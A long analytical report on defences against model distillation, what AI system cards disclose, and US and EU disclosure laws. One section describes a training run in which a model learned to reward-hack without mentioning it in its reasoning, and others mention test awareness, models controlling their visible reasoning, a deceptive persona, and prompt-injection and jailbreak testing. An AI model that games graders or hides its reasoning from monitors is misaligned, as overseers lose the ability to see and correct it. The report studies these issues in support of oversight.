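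DeepSeek answered OpenAI's accusation during peer review of its 2025 *Nature* paper on R1. Its researchers said R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, but accepted that the model's web training data would have included some text written by AI. Moonshot had not commented on OpenAI's September account when Johnson's article appeared.

A model can contain real innovations and also have learned from Claude, so the researchers' point about Kimi K3 doesn't settle whether Moonshot distilled anything. But it is relevant to how much distillation explains the quality of Chinese models. The policy researcher Helen Toner told a Senate committee in April 2026 that there was strong evidence of Chinese companies distilling American models, but that distillation was "far from the only factor" (Toner, 2026). *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) argues that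 policymakers should establish how much distillation contributes to the threat before they restrict AI models.

Anthropic has a stake in the answer. It supports American limits on the export of advanced chips to China, and the rapid progress of Chinese developers seems to show that those limits don't work. Anthropic argues that much of this progress depends on abilities taken from American models, and that companies need advanced chips to distil on a large scale. That would make the limits more effective than they look, and more necessary. This may be correct, but nobody has measured how much of the progress depends on those abilities. Toner's position fits the public evidence better than either the agencies' "critical core" or China's claim of independence.

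### What the new defences achieve

In October 2026, Anthropic said early evidence suggested that its new defences had cut the number of reasoning tokens distillers extract from Claude by around 90 to 99 percent, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters report. Anthropic restricted how customers' programs can handle a model's earlier reasoning, added classifiers that block attempts to extract it, and made repeated attempts more expensive. It has also closed tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began an attack.

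Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises. Suppose distillers took 1,000 tokens that Anthropic detected and 50 that it missed. If its defences cut the 1,000 to 10 but didn't affect the 50, Anthropic would measure a fall of 99 percent, but the true fall, from 1,050 to 60, would be 94 percent. As defences against familiar attacks improve, attacks that Anthropic doesn't know about make up a larger share of the remaining extraction.

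OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, reports how often attacks extracted hidden reasoning in the company's own tests. Attacks on reasoning from earlier requests succeeded 54.0 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning about the current request, the rate fell from 22.9 to 0.9 percent, according to DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026), a machine-written news summary.

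The improvement is large, but OpenAI measured it only against the attacks it tried. The company used six AI models as attackers, and a single figure for all six could hide one that did much better than the others. People who want the reasoning will also look for untested attacks, and OpenAI described the method behind the July campaign as novel.

The two companies' figures can't be compared. Anthropic's describes real customers but depends on detecting them, while OpenAI's comes from a test in which the company knew about every attack but had to choose the attackers itself. Neither figure shows how much worse the distillers' models become. The best available guide is Anthropic's comparison of student models. A distiller that loses all the reasoning but keeps the summaries might drop from 80.4 to 71.8 percent on a programming test, which is a real but limited loss. It can also keep collecting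 answers and grades.

Anthropic warned that distillers would move to less protected models unless other companies defended theirs too, 许 reports. OpenAI has told other developers about the July campaign through the Frontier Model Forum and says their models have the same weakness.

### What hiding the reasoning costs

Distillers are paying customers, and Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue by refusing their traffic, which 许 estimates at trillions of tokens. It admits that a company that did nothing would have an easier time. Some of its legitimate customers have had to rewrite their software to work with the new restrictions.

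The classifier also blocks some harmless requests. According to 许, this happens to fewer than one request in 1,000, but that could still mean several hundred errors for a customer who sends a million requests. Since 24 September 2026, Anthropic has charged for requests that the classifier blocks. This discourages distillers from trying repeatedly, but it also charges customers whose harmless requests were blocked by mistake.

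Customers also lose a way to supervise the model when its reasoning is hidden. O'Shei, a programmer, argues that they pay for reasoning tokens and need to read them when an AI agent carries out a long task by itself. The reasoning is often the first sign that the agent has stopped following its instructions. Someone who sees that sign may be able to intervene before the agent does something destructive, rather than learning of the problem from the damage. O'Shei concedes that written reasoning isn't always reliable, and relies on experience and argument without counting the accidents that visible reasoning has prevented.

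A summary is a poor substitute for this purpose. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 mini's typical summary was less than a quarter as long as the reasoning it described, and the customer can't tell what was left out. If the model briefly considered ignoring an instruction, a summary of how it solved the task might well not mention it.

Researchers have also lost a source of data. Interconnects notes that some prominent early research on reasoning used Gemini's reasoning traces, before Google hid them. Researchers can still study open models such as R1, which show their reasoning in full, but the findings may not apply to the closed models that most people use.

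Defences against distillation could also interfere with outside testing. Anthropic says it recognises distillers by large volumes of repetitive requests that concentrate on a few abilities. Researchers send much the same traffic when they run safety tests, because a test consists of many similar questions about one ability. The American agencies recommend that companies "subtly alter" their responses to suspected distillers in order to spoil the data. If a company did this to a researcher by mistake, the researcher would unknowingly publish wrong results about the model. An open refusal would be much less harmful, because the researcher would notice it and could complain.

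Full reasoning helps both a student model and a supervisor because it contains the steps that led to the result. To find out why an agent deleted a customer's files, an investigator needs the reasoning from only one session, which would teach another company's model almost nothing. Distillers need thousands of examples or more. A provider could therefore release the full reasoning after an accident, or show it to testers whose identity it has checked, without helping distillers much. Offering it to every customer on request would be riskier, because a distiller with 15,000 accounts could use each one to request reasoning for an accident that never happened.

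## What safety reports reveal about how models are built

When OpenAI, Google or Anthropic releases a major model, it usually publishes a long report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic call this report a system card. These reports contain very little direct description of how the company built the model, but readers can infer some of it from the accounts of faults and safeguards.

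### Many pages on testing, one on training

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has more than 90 pages, and about one of them covers how Google trained the model. Another 15 pages cover harmful manipulation, and 12 cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) has about 80 pages, with less than one on data and training.

Google used to draw criticism for disclosing too little. In April 2025, it published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model, and an AI governance expert called the report "meager", according to Kahn and Nolan (2025) in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*. The Argon report is long, but nearly all of it covers tests and safeguards. The table below compares it with the GPT-5.6 card (July 2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026).

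| Subject | OpenAI, GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Google, Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Public internet, partners' data, material from users, trainers and researchers | "Diverse datasets", filtered | Training section of about one page |
| Training method | Reinforcement learning, in general terms | The same, in almost the same words | Same section, plus a study of one faulty training run |
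| Compute | Over 700,000 chip-hours spent looking for weaknesses | No figure in the section on training | At launch: Google's largest pre-training so far |
| Internal use | Simulations based on internal traffic | Encryption, monitoring, alignment tests before staff get access | Effect of AI on Google's own AI research |
| Safeguards | Classifiers that watch the model as it writes, scans of conversations | Monitoring whenever the model uses tools | Live safeguards, account enforcement, special access for trusted users |
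| Test results | Scores for seven models, including declines | Scores set against GPT-5.6 Sol | Separate chapters on misuse, loss of control and alignment |

OpenAI described its training data in less detail in September's GPT-6 Astra card than in July's GPT-5.6 card. The GPT-5.6 card lists the kinds of sources and mentions classifiers that remove harmful material. In the Astra card's one sentence on the data, OpenAI says only that it used "diverse datasets" and filtered them, partly to reduce personal information. Neither card's training section gives the model's size, architecture or compute.

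OpenAI still discloses some details of Astra's training that the Astra card leaves out. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which European law requires and which is dated the day before the card, covers the types and quantities of training data. It also states that GPT-6 Astra is not a modification or fine-tuned version of an earlier model. This would be useful to a competitor because it means OpenAI did not make Astra by giving GPT-5.6 extra training.

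Google gave a clue about compute when it launched Argon, saying that the model had undergone the company's largest pre-training so far, according to *谷歌推出了个“做题家”* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 字母榜. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Competitors learn that Google is still scaling up this stage, but they can't tell by how much without a figure for an earlier model.

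OpenAI was more exact about the compute it used for safety. It searched automatically for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, using the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on A100 chips, or about a month on a thousand of them. The figure is useful because finding no serious jailbreaks would mean more after a long search. Companies are also happy to publish such figures, which make them look careful and don't help competitors train models.

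### What a risk rating gives away

OpenAI rates how dangerous its models' abilities are under its Preparedness Framework, which ties safeguards to those ratings. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 could not carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target by itself. Eight weeks later, it rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level. OpenAI says this means that Astra, given the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

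The next step came on 17 November with OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). According to the ratings quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), both models are Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical risks. GPT-6.2 Astra is also High for AI self-improvement, the category for models that can help to develop AI. OpenAI calls it the first model at that level that it is deploying externally, which leaves open whether an internal model reached that level earlier.

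A rival can see from these ratings how fast OpenAI is moving and which abilities are within reach, and a spy can see which weights are most worth stealing, but neither learns how OpenAI produced the abilities. Governments and the people who defend computer networks get a warning they could hardly get any other way. That benefit seems to outweigh the risk of helping rivals and spies, particularly since customers would discover much of what the model can do soon after its release.

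A public rating also commits the company to safeguards. Because of Astra's cyber abilities, OpenAI's framework required them even for use by its own staff, and the card describes them in some detail. OpenAI encrypts the saved copies of the model, monitors every internal run in which the model uses tools, and has people on call who can stop a run. It also paused internal work that didn't meet the new rules until that work complied. These details wouldn't help anyone build a model, but they would give an intruder a rough idea of the defences.

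Google's report on Argon mainly finds that the model does not significantly speed up AI research as a whole, and that some parts of the research are becoming automated while people remain involved. These findings matter for safety because AI that improves AI could advance faster than people can supervise it. They are also commercially useful because they indicate how much work Google gets out of its own models. A competitor who compares them with OpenAI's High rating might conclude that OpenAI is ahead in automating research, but the comparison is shaky because the two companies use different thresholds and tests.

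A safety statement can even reveal a company's training schedule. In 2026 an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's controls on training and testing. OpenAI later said it had paused some training for two weeks to fix them, held back larger reinforcement learning runs for future versions of Astra for longer, and restarted a large one on 28 August. It gave these details to show that it had taken the incident seriously, but competitors could also learn from them that it planned to improve Astra through large reinforcement learning runs, and when it had resumed that work.

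### Comparisons between models

Reports usually compare a new model's scores with an older model's. When a score improves, the company often explains why, and these explanations are the closest system cards come to revealing a method.

The GPT-6 Astra card gives a good example in its results on prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page or document for the model to follow. OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker. In the company's internal test, Astra withstood 99.79 percent of these attacks, up from 96.23 percent, which cut the share that succeeded to about an eighteenth. These results show rival developers that this kind of training works and how well, which may be the most useful fact for them in the card's opening chapters. But a company that copies the method still has to build its own attacker, and the copying makes its model harder to hijack.

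OpenAI is vaguer about alignment, meaning how far the model does what its developers and users intend. It attributes Astra's improvement to changes ranging from the composition of the pre-training data to the grading in reinforcement learning. Competitors can learn from this where to look, but that range covers most of the process of building a model.

The scores are hard to compare across companies, so a reader can't tell which model is safer from the percentages alone. 字母榜 reports that in Google's launch figures, prompt injections from the security company Gray Swan succeeded 0.7 percent of the time against Argon and 8.5 percent against GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's internal test would suggest about 0.2 percent for Astra. Both figures for Astra can be right, because the attacks were different and the result depends heavily on how successes are counted. For example, an attacker who succeeds on 0.21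 percent of independent tries has about an 8 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 40 tries.

The model in the report may also differ from the one that people use. OpenAI runs many of its safety tests on the bare model, without the filters its products add, so the products should be safer than the tested model. By contrast, Google first gave Gemini 4 Argon to trusted cyber defenders without its cyber guardrails and planned to release it to developers, businesses and consumers later, according to *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026).

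Test scores are harder to interpret when a model can tell that it is being tested. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra, while scoring about the same on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI is losing ground, because the tests become more misleading and the challenges harder as models improve. He may be right, but similar scores don't prove it. The comparison does show why a company should publish signs of test awareness alongside the scores, which would otherwise look more reassuring than they are. It can do this without hurting its competitive position.

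Anthropic has used comparisons between models to avoid repeating its work. In a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) argued mainly from evidence about Claude Opus 4, which it had studied especially closely. It found Claude Opus 4.1 similar enough for the same argument to cover it. Readers learned that the newer model was not a large step up in ability or risk, but they learned nothing about how Anthropic had made either model.

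### A penalty that taught a model to keep quiet

The most informative disclosure in Google's report concerns a mistake in reinforcement learning. Models trained this way sometimes find shortcuts that earn a high score from the grader without doing the task. For instance, a model asked to write a program that passes a set of tests may write one that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers. Researchers call this reward hacking, and developers try to discourage it with a penalty.

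*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well as to its solutions. A model can avoid such a penalty by giving up the shortcut, or by using it without writing about it.

An invented example shows why training may teach a model to take shortcuts without mentioning them. Suppose honest work earns one point 40 percent of the time. A shortcut always earns the point, but the model loses it if the grader detects the shortcut. The grader detects 90 percent of the shortcuts mentioned in the model's reasoning and 30 percent of those that aren't. On average, honest work then earns 0.4 points, a mentioned shortcut 0.1 and an unmentioned shortcut 0.7. Training reinforces the behaviour that earns the most points, so it pushes the model towards unmentioned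 shortcuts.

Google found something similar when it analysed the run, which was small and not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, quotes the results from the full report. During training, words to do with hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26 percent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took silently rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

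It is tempting to read the 61 percent as a fall in the number of openly discussed shortcuts, but the figures don't fit together that way. Take 1,000 shortcuts at the start, 888 of them open and 112 silent. A 61 percent fall would leave 346 open ones. If these made up the remaining 63.6 percent at the end, there would be about 544 shortcuts in total, barely half the original number, even though the signs of hacking had increased. Suppose instead that the total rose in line with those signs, to 1,260. Then about 801 would be open and 459 silent. The model would have discussed nearly as many shortcuts as before, but in fewer or blander words, and would have taken four times as many in silence. (This is only approximate, because suspicious features in a solution are not the same as confirmed shortcuts.)

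Google checked whether the penalty was responsible by looking at a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before. This is decent evidence that the penalty stopped the model from mentioning them in the other run. It doesn't show that the penalty caused the additional shortcuts, since models may discover more of them as training continues anyway. The evidence also comes from one small run that Google analysed afterwards, and the effect could be larger or smaller in a leading model.

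A developer who monitored only the model's words would have seen talk of hacking fall by more than half and might well have concluded that the training was working. Outsiders can now ask whether the same thing has happened with other models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning. The model may do fewer incriminating things, and OpenAI's tests do suggest that it breaks safety and security restrictions less often, but it may also disclose less of what it does. Google's finding doesn't show that OpenAI made the same mistake, but it does show that the reasoning alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

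A competitor learns much less. Google uses reinforcement learning, has graders that look for shortcuts, and let a grader see the reasoning in at least one run. Any company able to train a leading model would have guessed most of this. The advice to leave reasoning alone isn't new, since OpenAI gave it when introducing o1 in 2024. Google has added numbers, and a rival that takes them seriously will end up with a model that is easier to supervise. There is hardly any safety reason to keep a finding like this secret, and the main drawback for Google in publishing it is embarrassment.

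A model's faults can reveal more about its training data than the company's general description does. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, reports that early versions of the model sometimes took on the character of a deceptive AI. The character came from fictional transcripts that Anthropic had published with an earlier study and that had ended up in the model's training data. After reading this, other developers could check their own data for the same transcripts.

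### Looking inside a model without revealing its size

Interpretability researchers study the numbers inside a model to find out what it is doing, and their papers could easily reveal its dimensions. For example, if a chart has one point for each layer, anyone can count the layers.

Anthropic has avoided revealing how many layers its models have by describing positions in relative terms. In a 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, its researchers examined a layer in the middle of the model. In a 2025 study, they planted concepts in Claude models to test whether the models could detect them, and got the best results about two thirds of the way through, which could be layer 40 of 60 or layer 80 of 120. In the 2024 study, they also reported as many as 34 million features, which are patterns of activity that stand for something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The researchers choose how many features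 their tool looks for, so this number doesn't reveal the model's width.

Withholding the number of layers does little harm to research. Researchers who want to try the same experiment on an open model with a different number of layers need the relative position anyway. They can't repeat it on Claude because they don't have the weights, and knowing the number of layers wouldn't help.

Developers have also begun to use models' internal computations in their products. OpenAI serves GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra with activation classifiers, which monitor activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. The classifiers run while the model writes and can stop an unsafe answer before it is finished. Competitors learn from this that such a system is practical for a large commercial service. They don't learn the models' dimensions, and the technique makes a model safer rather than more capable.

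### Reports that change after publication

Companies publish system cards as web pages and edit them afterwards. OpenAI changed the GPT-6 Astra card on three dates in September 2026 and listed the changes in a log at the top.

Some of the edits change the scores or how to interpret them. On 9 September, six days after publication, OpenAI explained which of its alignment tests it had built after training the model. This matters because scores on tests that resemble the training can be too high. It also added that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. On 22 September, it corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, after finding that it had set up the earlier runs wrongly.

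The 9 September edit also removed a chart from the section on metagaming, OpenAI's word for a model reasoning about how somebody will grade or monitor it instead of just doing the task. OpenAI said it removed the chart to reduce confusion, and added examples of the model's reasoning to show the difference between thinking about the grader and acting on that thought in a way that undermines the test. These changes may well be an improvement, but the log has only written descriptions of them, without the chart or the old HealthBench scores, so readers need a saved copy of the original page to judge the edits. OpenAI could easily fix this by leaving the earlier versions online.

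The log leaves out some subtler changes. OpenAI compares each new model with the latest versions of older models, whose scores may differ from those it published at their launch. It also revises the tests. In the GPT-5.6 card, it merged "hate" and "harassment" into one category and renamed "violence" as "gore", and in the GPT-6 Astra card it dropped two prompt-injection tests because recent models had become too good at them. Each change is reasonable, but together they make it difficult to follow a model family over several years. OpenAI warns that readers generally shouldn't compare scores from different cards.

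One such change prevented OpenAI from checking a forecast. Before releasing a model, the company takes real conversations with the previous model, has the new one rewrite the last answer, and counts how many of the new answers break its rules. It used an early form of this method to predict how GPT-5.5 would behave in use. By the time of the GPT-5.6 card, it had changed the method so much that it could no longer compare the prediction with what happened. OpenAI openly acknowledges this and says it will prioritise such checks in future cards, but without one, the GPT-5.5 prediction is of little use to readers.

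Reports also have gaps because some tests have not been invented yet. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, better than any model available in October 2026. Nobody knew this when Google released it, because the benchmark that measures the ability did not exist. That skill could make a model harder to supervise through its reasoning, so the report left out something important even though it was complete by the standards of its day.

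### The subjects that stay dark

The average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58, then fell to about 40 in 2025. Training data remained one of the most opaque subjects. The latest edition dates from December 2025, so it covers none of the 2026 reports.

A company can write a full paragraph about its training data without disclosing how it got the data. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, part of that edition, reproduces Google's answer to a question about how it acquires training data. Google replied that it uses most of the usual methods, then listed web documents, code, images, audio and video, followed by several kinds of data for later training. The answer, which scored zero, describes what the data consists of but doesn't specify how Google acquired each kind. A video, for example, might be licensed, uploaded by a user or downloaded automatically,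 and the difference matters to whoever made it.

The data paragraph in the GPT-5.6 card separates public web pages from data that OpenAI obtains through partners and data from its users, but it doesn't give the proportions or name a partner. The GPT-6 Astra card drops the distinction between these sources.

OpenAI has become a little more open about how its models behave in use. It estimated from its rewritten conversations that about 8.6 in 100,000 of GPT-5.6 Sol's turns would break OpenAI's rules on harassment. It expected sexual content that breaks the rules to rise from 0.05 to 0.07 percent of turns, and bad answers about mental health to fall from 0.03 to 0.02 percent. The estimates cover only ChatGPT text conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. A program judged the turns.

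These rates are more useful to the public than a score on a deliberately difficult test, which can't show how often something goes wrong in ordinary use. They would be more useful still if OpenAI also published the number of conversations, because a rate of 8.6 in 100,000 comes to 86 cases in a million turns and 86,000 in a billion. Publishing that total wouldn't reveal anything about how OpenAI builds its models, though it might reveal how well the business is doing.

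## What the law requires developers to publish or lets them withhold

Developers used to decide what went into a system card. Laws in the European Union and California now require parts of these reports, and New York will do so from January 2027. Regulators may need facts that a developer's rivals would also want, so these laws mostly require developers to disclose different information to different readers. California's separate law on training data makes no such distinction, and Elon Musk's company xAI has challenged it in court.

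### Europe's three audiences

Under Article 53 of the EU's AI Act, a company that offers a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, must keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The company must also give a shorter set of documents to companies that build the model into their own products, and publish a summary of the content it used for training.

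A Code of Practice from 2025 spells out these duties and adds detail on models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Signing is voluntary but gives companies a convenient way to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

| Information | The public | Companies that build on the model | The AI Office |
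|---|---|---|---|
| Size and architecture | Nothing required | Both, though the Code accepts a range for size | Both, with size to two significant figures |
| Training compute | Nothing required | Nothing required | Yes |
| Training data | Summary on an official template | Type, origin and how the company selected it | The same in more detail, including amounts |
| Risk assessment and safeguards | Summary, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | Nothing required | Full report when the model goes on sale |

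The AI Office can therefore obtain nearly everything that OpenAI left out of its GPT-4 report, but customers get much less. The highest size range on the Code's form is "more than 1 trillion" weights. Li's estimate for GPT-5.5, 1.5 to 15.1 trillion, lies entirely within that range, so if the estimate is right, the official answer would not narrow it.

Article 78 requires the authorities to request only the information they strictly need, keep it secure and protect any trade secrets in it. These duties matter because the AI Office may hold the secrets of many competing developers, and a single break-in could expose them all.

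Companies partly decide how much the public sees. Signatories of the Code publish a summary of their risk report only "if and insofar as necessary" to deal with systemic risk, and they may remove commercially sensitive material and anything that would weaken a safeguard. The training summary is compulsory, but its template allows broad answers. For text, a company ticks one of three sizes: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The middle range spans a factor of 10,000.

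The template requires more detail about websites. A large company must name the domains that supplied the most scraped content, up to a tenth of all those it scraped. Publishers can use the list to check whether a developer took their work. A rival could use it to find data, but it still wouldn't know the proportions of the data or how it was filtered, which are harder to work out.

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has had the power to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

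### Redaction in California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and covers developers of "frontier" models, which it defines by training compute. Its heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a frontier AI framework that explains how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks. The framework must also cover the company's own use of its models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's guide to the law, *California's SB 53*.

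Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report with each new model. The required contents are mostly basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say whether outsiders took part. The law firm ZwillGen notes that a system card, which companies once published voluntarily, can serve as this report. SB 53 doesn't require either document to give the model's size, architecture, training compute or training data.

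Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must then describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

Readers can therefore see that something is missing, and an investigator can later check whether the reason was genuine. But nobody outside the company has to approve a redaction beforehand. The rule is also easy to avoid, because it applies only to text that a developer wrote and then removed. SB 53 requires summaries of risk assessments, and a developer that leaves an awkward detail out of its summary does not have to explain the omission, because it is not a redaction. The law does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which limits how selective a summary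 can be.

Large developers must give California some safety information that the public doesn't see. They send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their own models internally. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or sooner if someone is in imminent danger of death or injury. Officials may share these reports with the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but the public can't obtain them through a records request, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). From 2027 the office must publish an annual summary with the companies' identities removed, which will show how often incidents happen but won't help customers compare developers.

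New York's rules on redaction were stricter at first. The RAISE Act, as Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, required developers to let the attorney general and the state's homeland security division see their unredacted safety protocols, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Officials could have compared these with the public versions without first opening an investigation.

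Hochul signed a substantially rewritten version of the RAISE Act in March 2026. It closely tracks California's law, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), so developers should be able to use much the same redacted documents in both states. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment also cut the maximum penalties by nine tenths, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company with just over $500 million in revenue would lose at most about 0.2 percent of that revenue for a first violation, so its reputation may be the stronger reason to comply.

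### What a compute threshold gives away

A law that applies only above a certain amount of training compute can itself reveal something. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, and the Commission publishes a list of systemic-risk models. California and New York set their threshold for frontier models at 10^26. If *C* is the compute used in a training run, a developer that accepts the American duties because of that run has in effect announced that

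*C* > 10^26.

This is only a lower bound. Runs of 2 × 10^26 and 5 × 10^27 operations trigger the same duties, although the second uses 25 times as much compute. By comparison, AI21 Labs published a figure in 2024 that showed almost exactly how much compute it had used.

The bound says even less about a model's size. A common rule of thumb for training a language model is

*C* ≈ 6*ND*,

where *N* is the number of weights used for each token and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 100 billion weights would reach 10^26 operations after about 167 trillion tokens, and one with a trillion weights after about 17 trillion. Both satisfy the bound, as do countless combinations in between. In a mixture-of-experts model, the total number of weights could be much larger than *N*.

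The legal definitions weaken the inference further. California counts the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards its threshold of 10^26 operations, so the first stage of training may have used less than that. Its law also covers developers that have started a training run and intend to pass the threshold. One such model is enough to make a company a frontier developer, and its customers may be using a different model. In Europe, the Commission can put a model trained with less than 10^25 operations on its list for other reasons, such as its reach among business users.

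An observer can learn the most about a model's compute by combining two thresholds. If the compute is above Europe's threshold but below the American one, it lies between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, a tenfold range. The largest models exceed both thresholds, so the thresholds set no upper limit on their compute.

A rival gains very little from any of this. At 400 trillion useful operations a second per chip, 10^26 operations take about 29,000 chips 100 days. A rival who knows that a leading developer has used at least that much hardware still doesn't know how to use it well.

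New York's amendment removed one clue of this kind. Morrison Foerster point out that the original act used compute to decide which developers counted as large, but the final one uses revenue. A company that accepts the additional duties now reveals that it earned more than $500 million in the previous year, which its investors probably knew already.

### xAI's fight over training data

California's AB 2013 requires developers to post a summary of the data they used to train any generative AI system released to Californians since January 2022. The summary must cover, among other things, the sources or owners of the datasets, whether they include copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer bought or licensed them. Unlike SB 53, the law has no clause that lets developers redact trade secrets.

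xAI sued in December 2025, days before the law took effect. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and argued that its datasets are valuable because they are secret, as Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported. The company relies on the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments to the US Constitution, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta*. The Fifth Amendment argument bears most directly on secrecy. It forbids the government to take private property without compensation, and xAI says that forcing it to publish a trade secret amounts to taking it.

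A federal court in California accepted that xAI could sue over the state's AI training data law, because the state had not ruled out enforcing it against the company. But the court refused to suspend the law while the case continued. To win on the Fifth Amendment, xAI had to show that the details it would have to publish were trade secrets, and the court found its argument too abstract, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*.

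xAI could still repair this weakness. Companies in trade-secret cases often show a judge confidential material under seal, so it could identify particular datasets and explain what a rival would gain from knowing about each. That would be much harder to do for a broad statement that a company trained on public web pages than for the name of an obscure supplier.

A bigger obstacle for xAI is its claim that the law is a "per se" taking, the kind that occurs when a government occupies someone's land or leaves the owner with no use of it. A commentator at the Institute for Law & AI knew of no case in which anyone had won that argument over trade secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court accepted that trade secrets can be property, but it protected Monsanto's pesticide data most clearly for the years in which federal law guaranteed confidentiality, and California gave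 AI developers no such guarantee. xAI's best reply is probably that AB 2013 applies retroactively, since the company released its first model in 2023, before the state passed the law.

xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, calling the judge's decision "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026) reports in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which a coalition of 28 scholars and civil society groups joined, supports California. The court's opinion was due later in 2026, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a page by an advocacy group that also backs the state. The refusal to suspend the law left it in force during the appeal.

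CAIDP adds that Anthropic and OpenAI were already working to comply. If two of xAI's main rivals can publish such summaries without obvious harm, the law looks less destructive than xAI claims. This isn't conclusive, because a precise summary may harm a company much more than a vague one, and the courts haven't yet decided how precise a summary must be. A win for xAI could encourage developers to challenge any disclosure law that lacks an exception for trade secrets, including laws that cover more than training data.

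### What Congress might require

Members of Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI in early December 2026, but none had become law. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). None would override stronger state laws, so California's rules on redaction would still apply. They differ in who would get inside access to the companies.

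The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would give the government the most direct access. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before anyone, including the companies' own staff, used them. The draft's sponsors also want compulsory safety frameworks, incident reports and more transparency, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

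The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body, require companies to set limits on how fast their models' abilities grow or on the "inputs" to developing them. Training compute is an obvious input, and officials can't check a limit on it without knowing how much a company uses, so developers would probably have to give the government figures they have refused to publish since GPT-4. Most of the draft would take effect only after 18 months, which means mid-2028 even if Congress passed it at once.

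Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Hashim and colleagues write that both bills rely on independent organisations to examine models, so private assessors would see much of what government staff would see under the SAFE AI Act.

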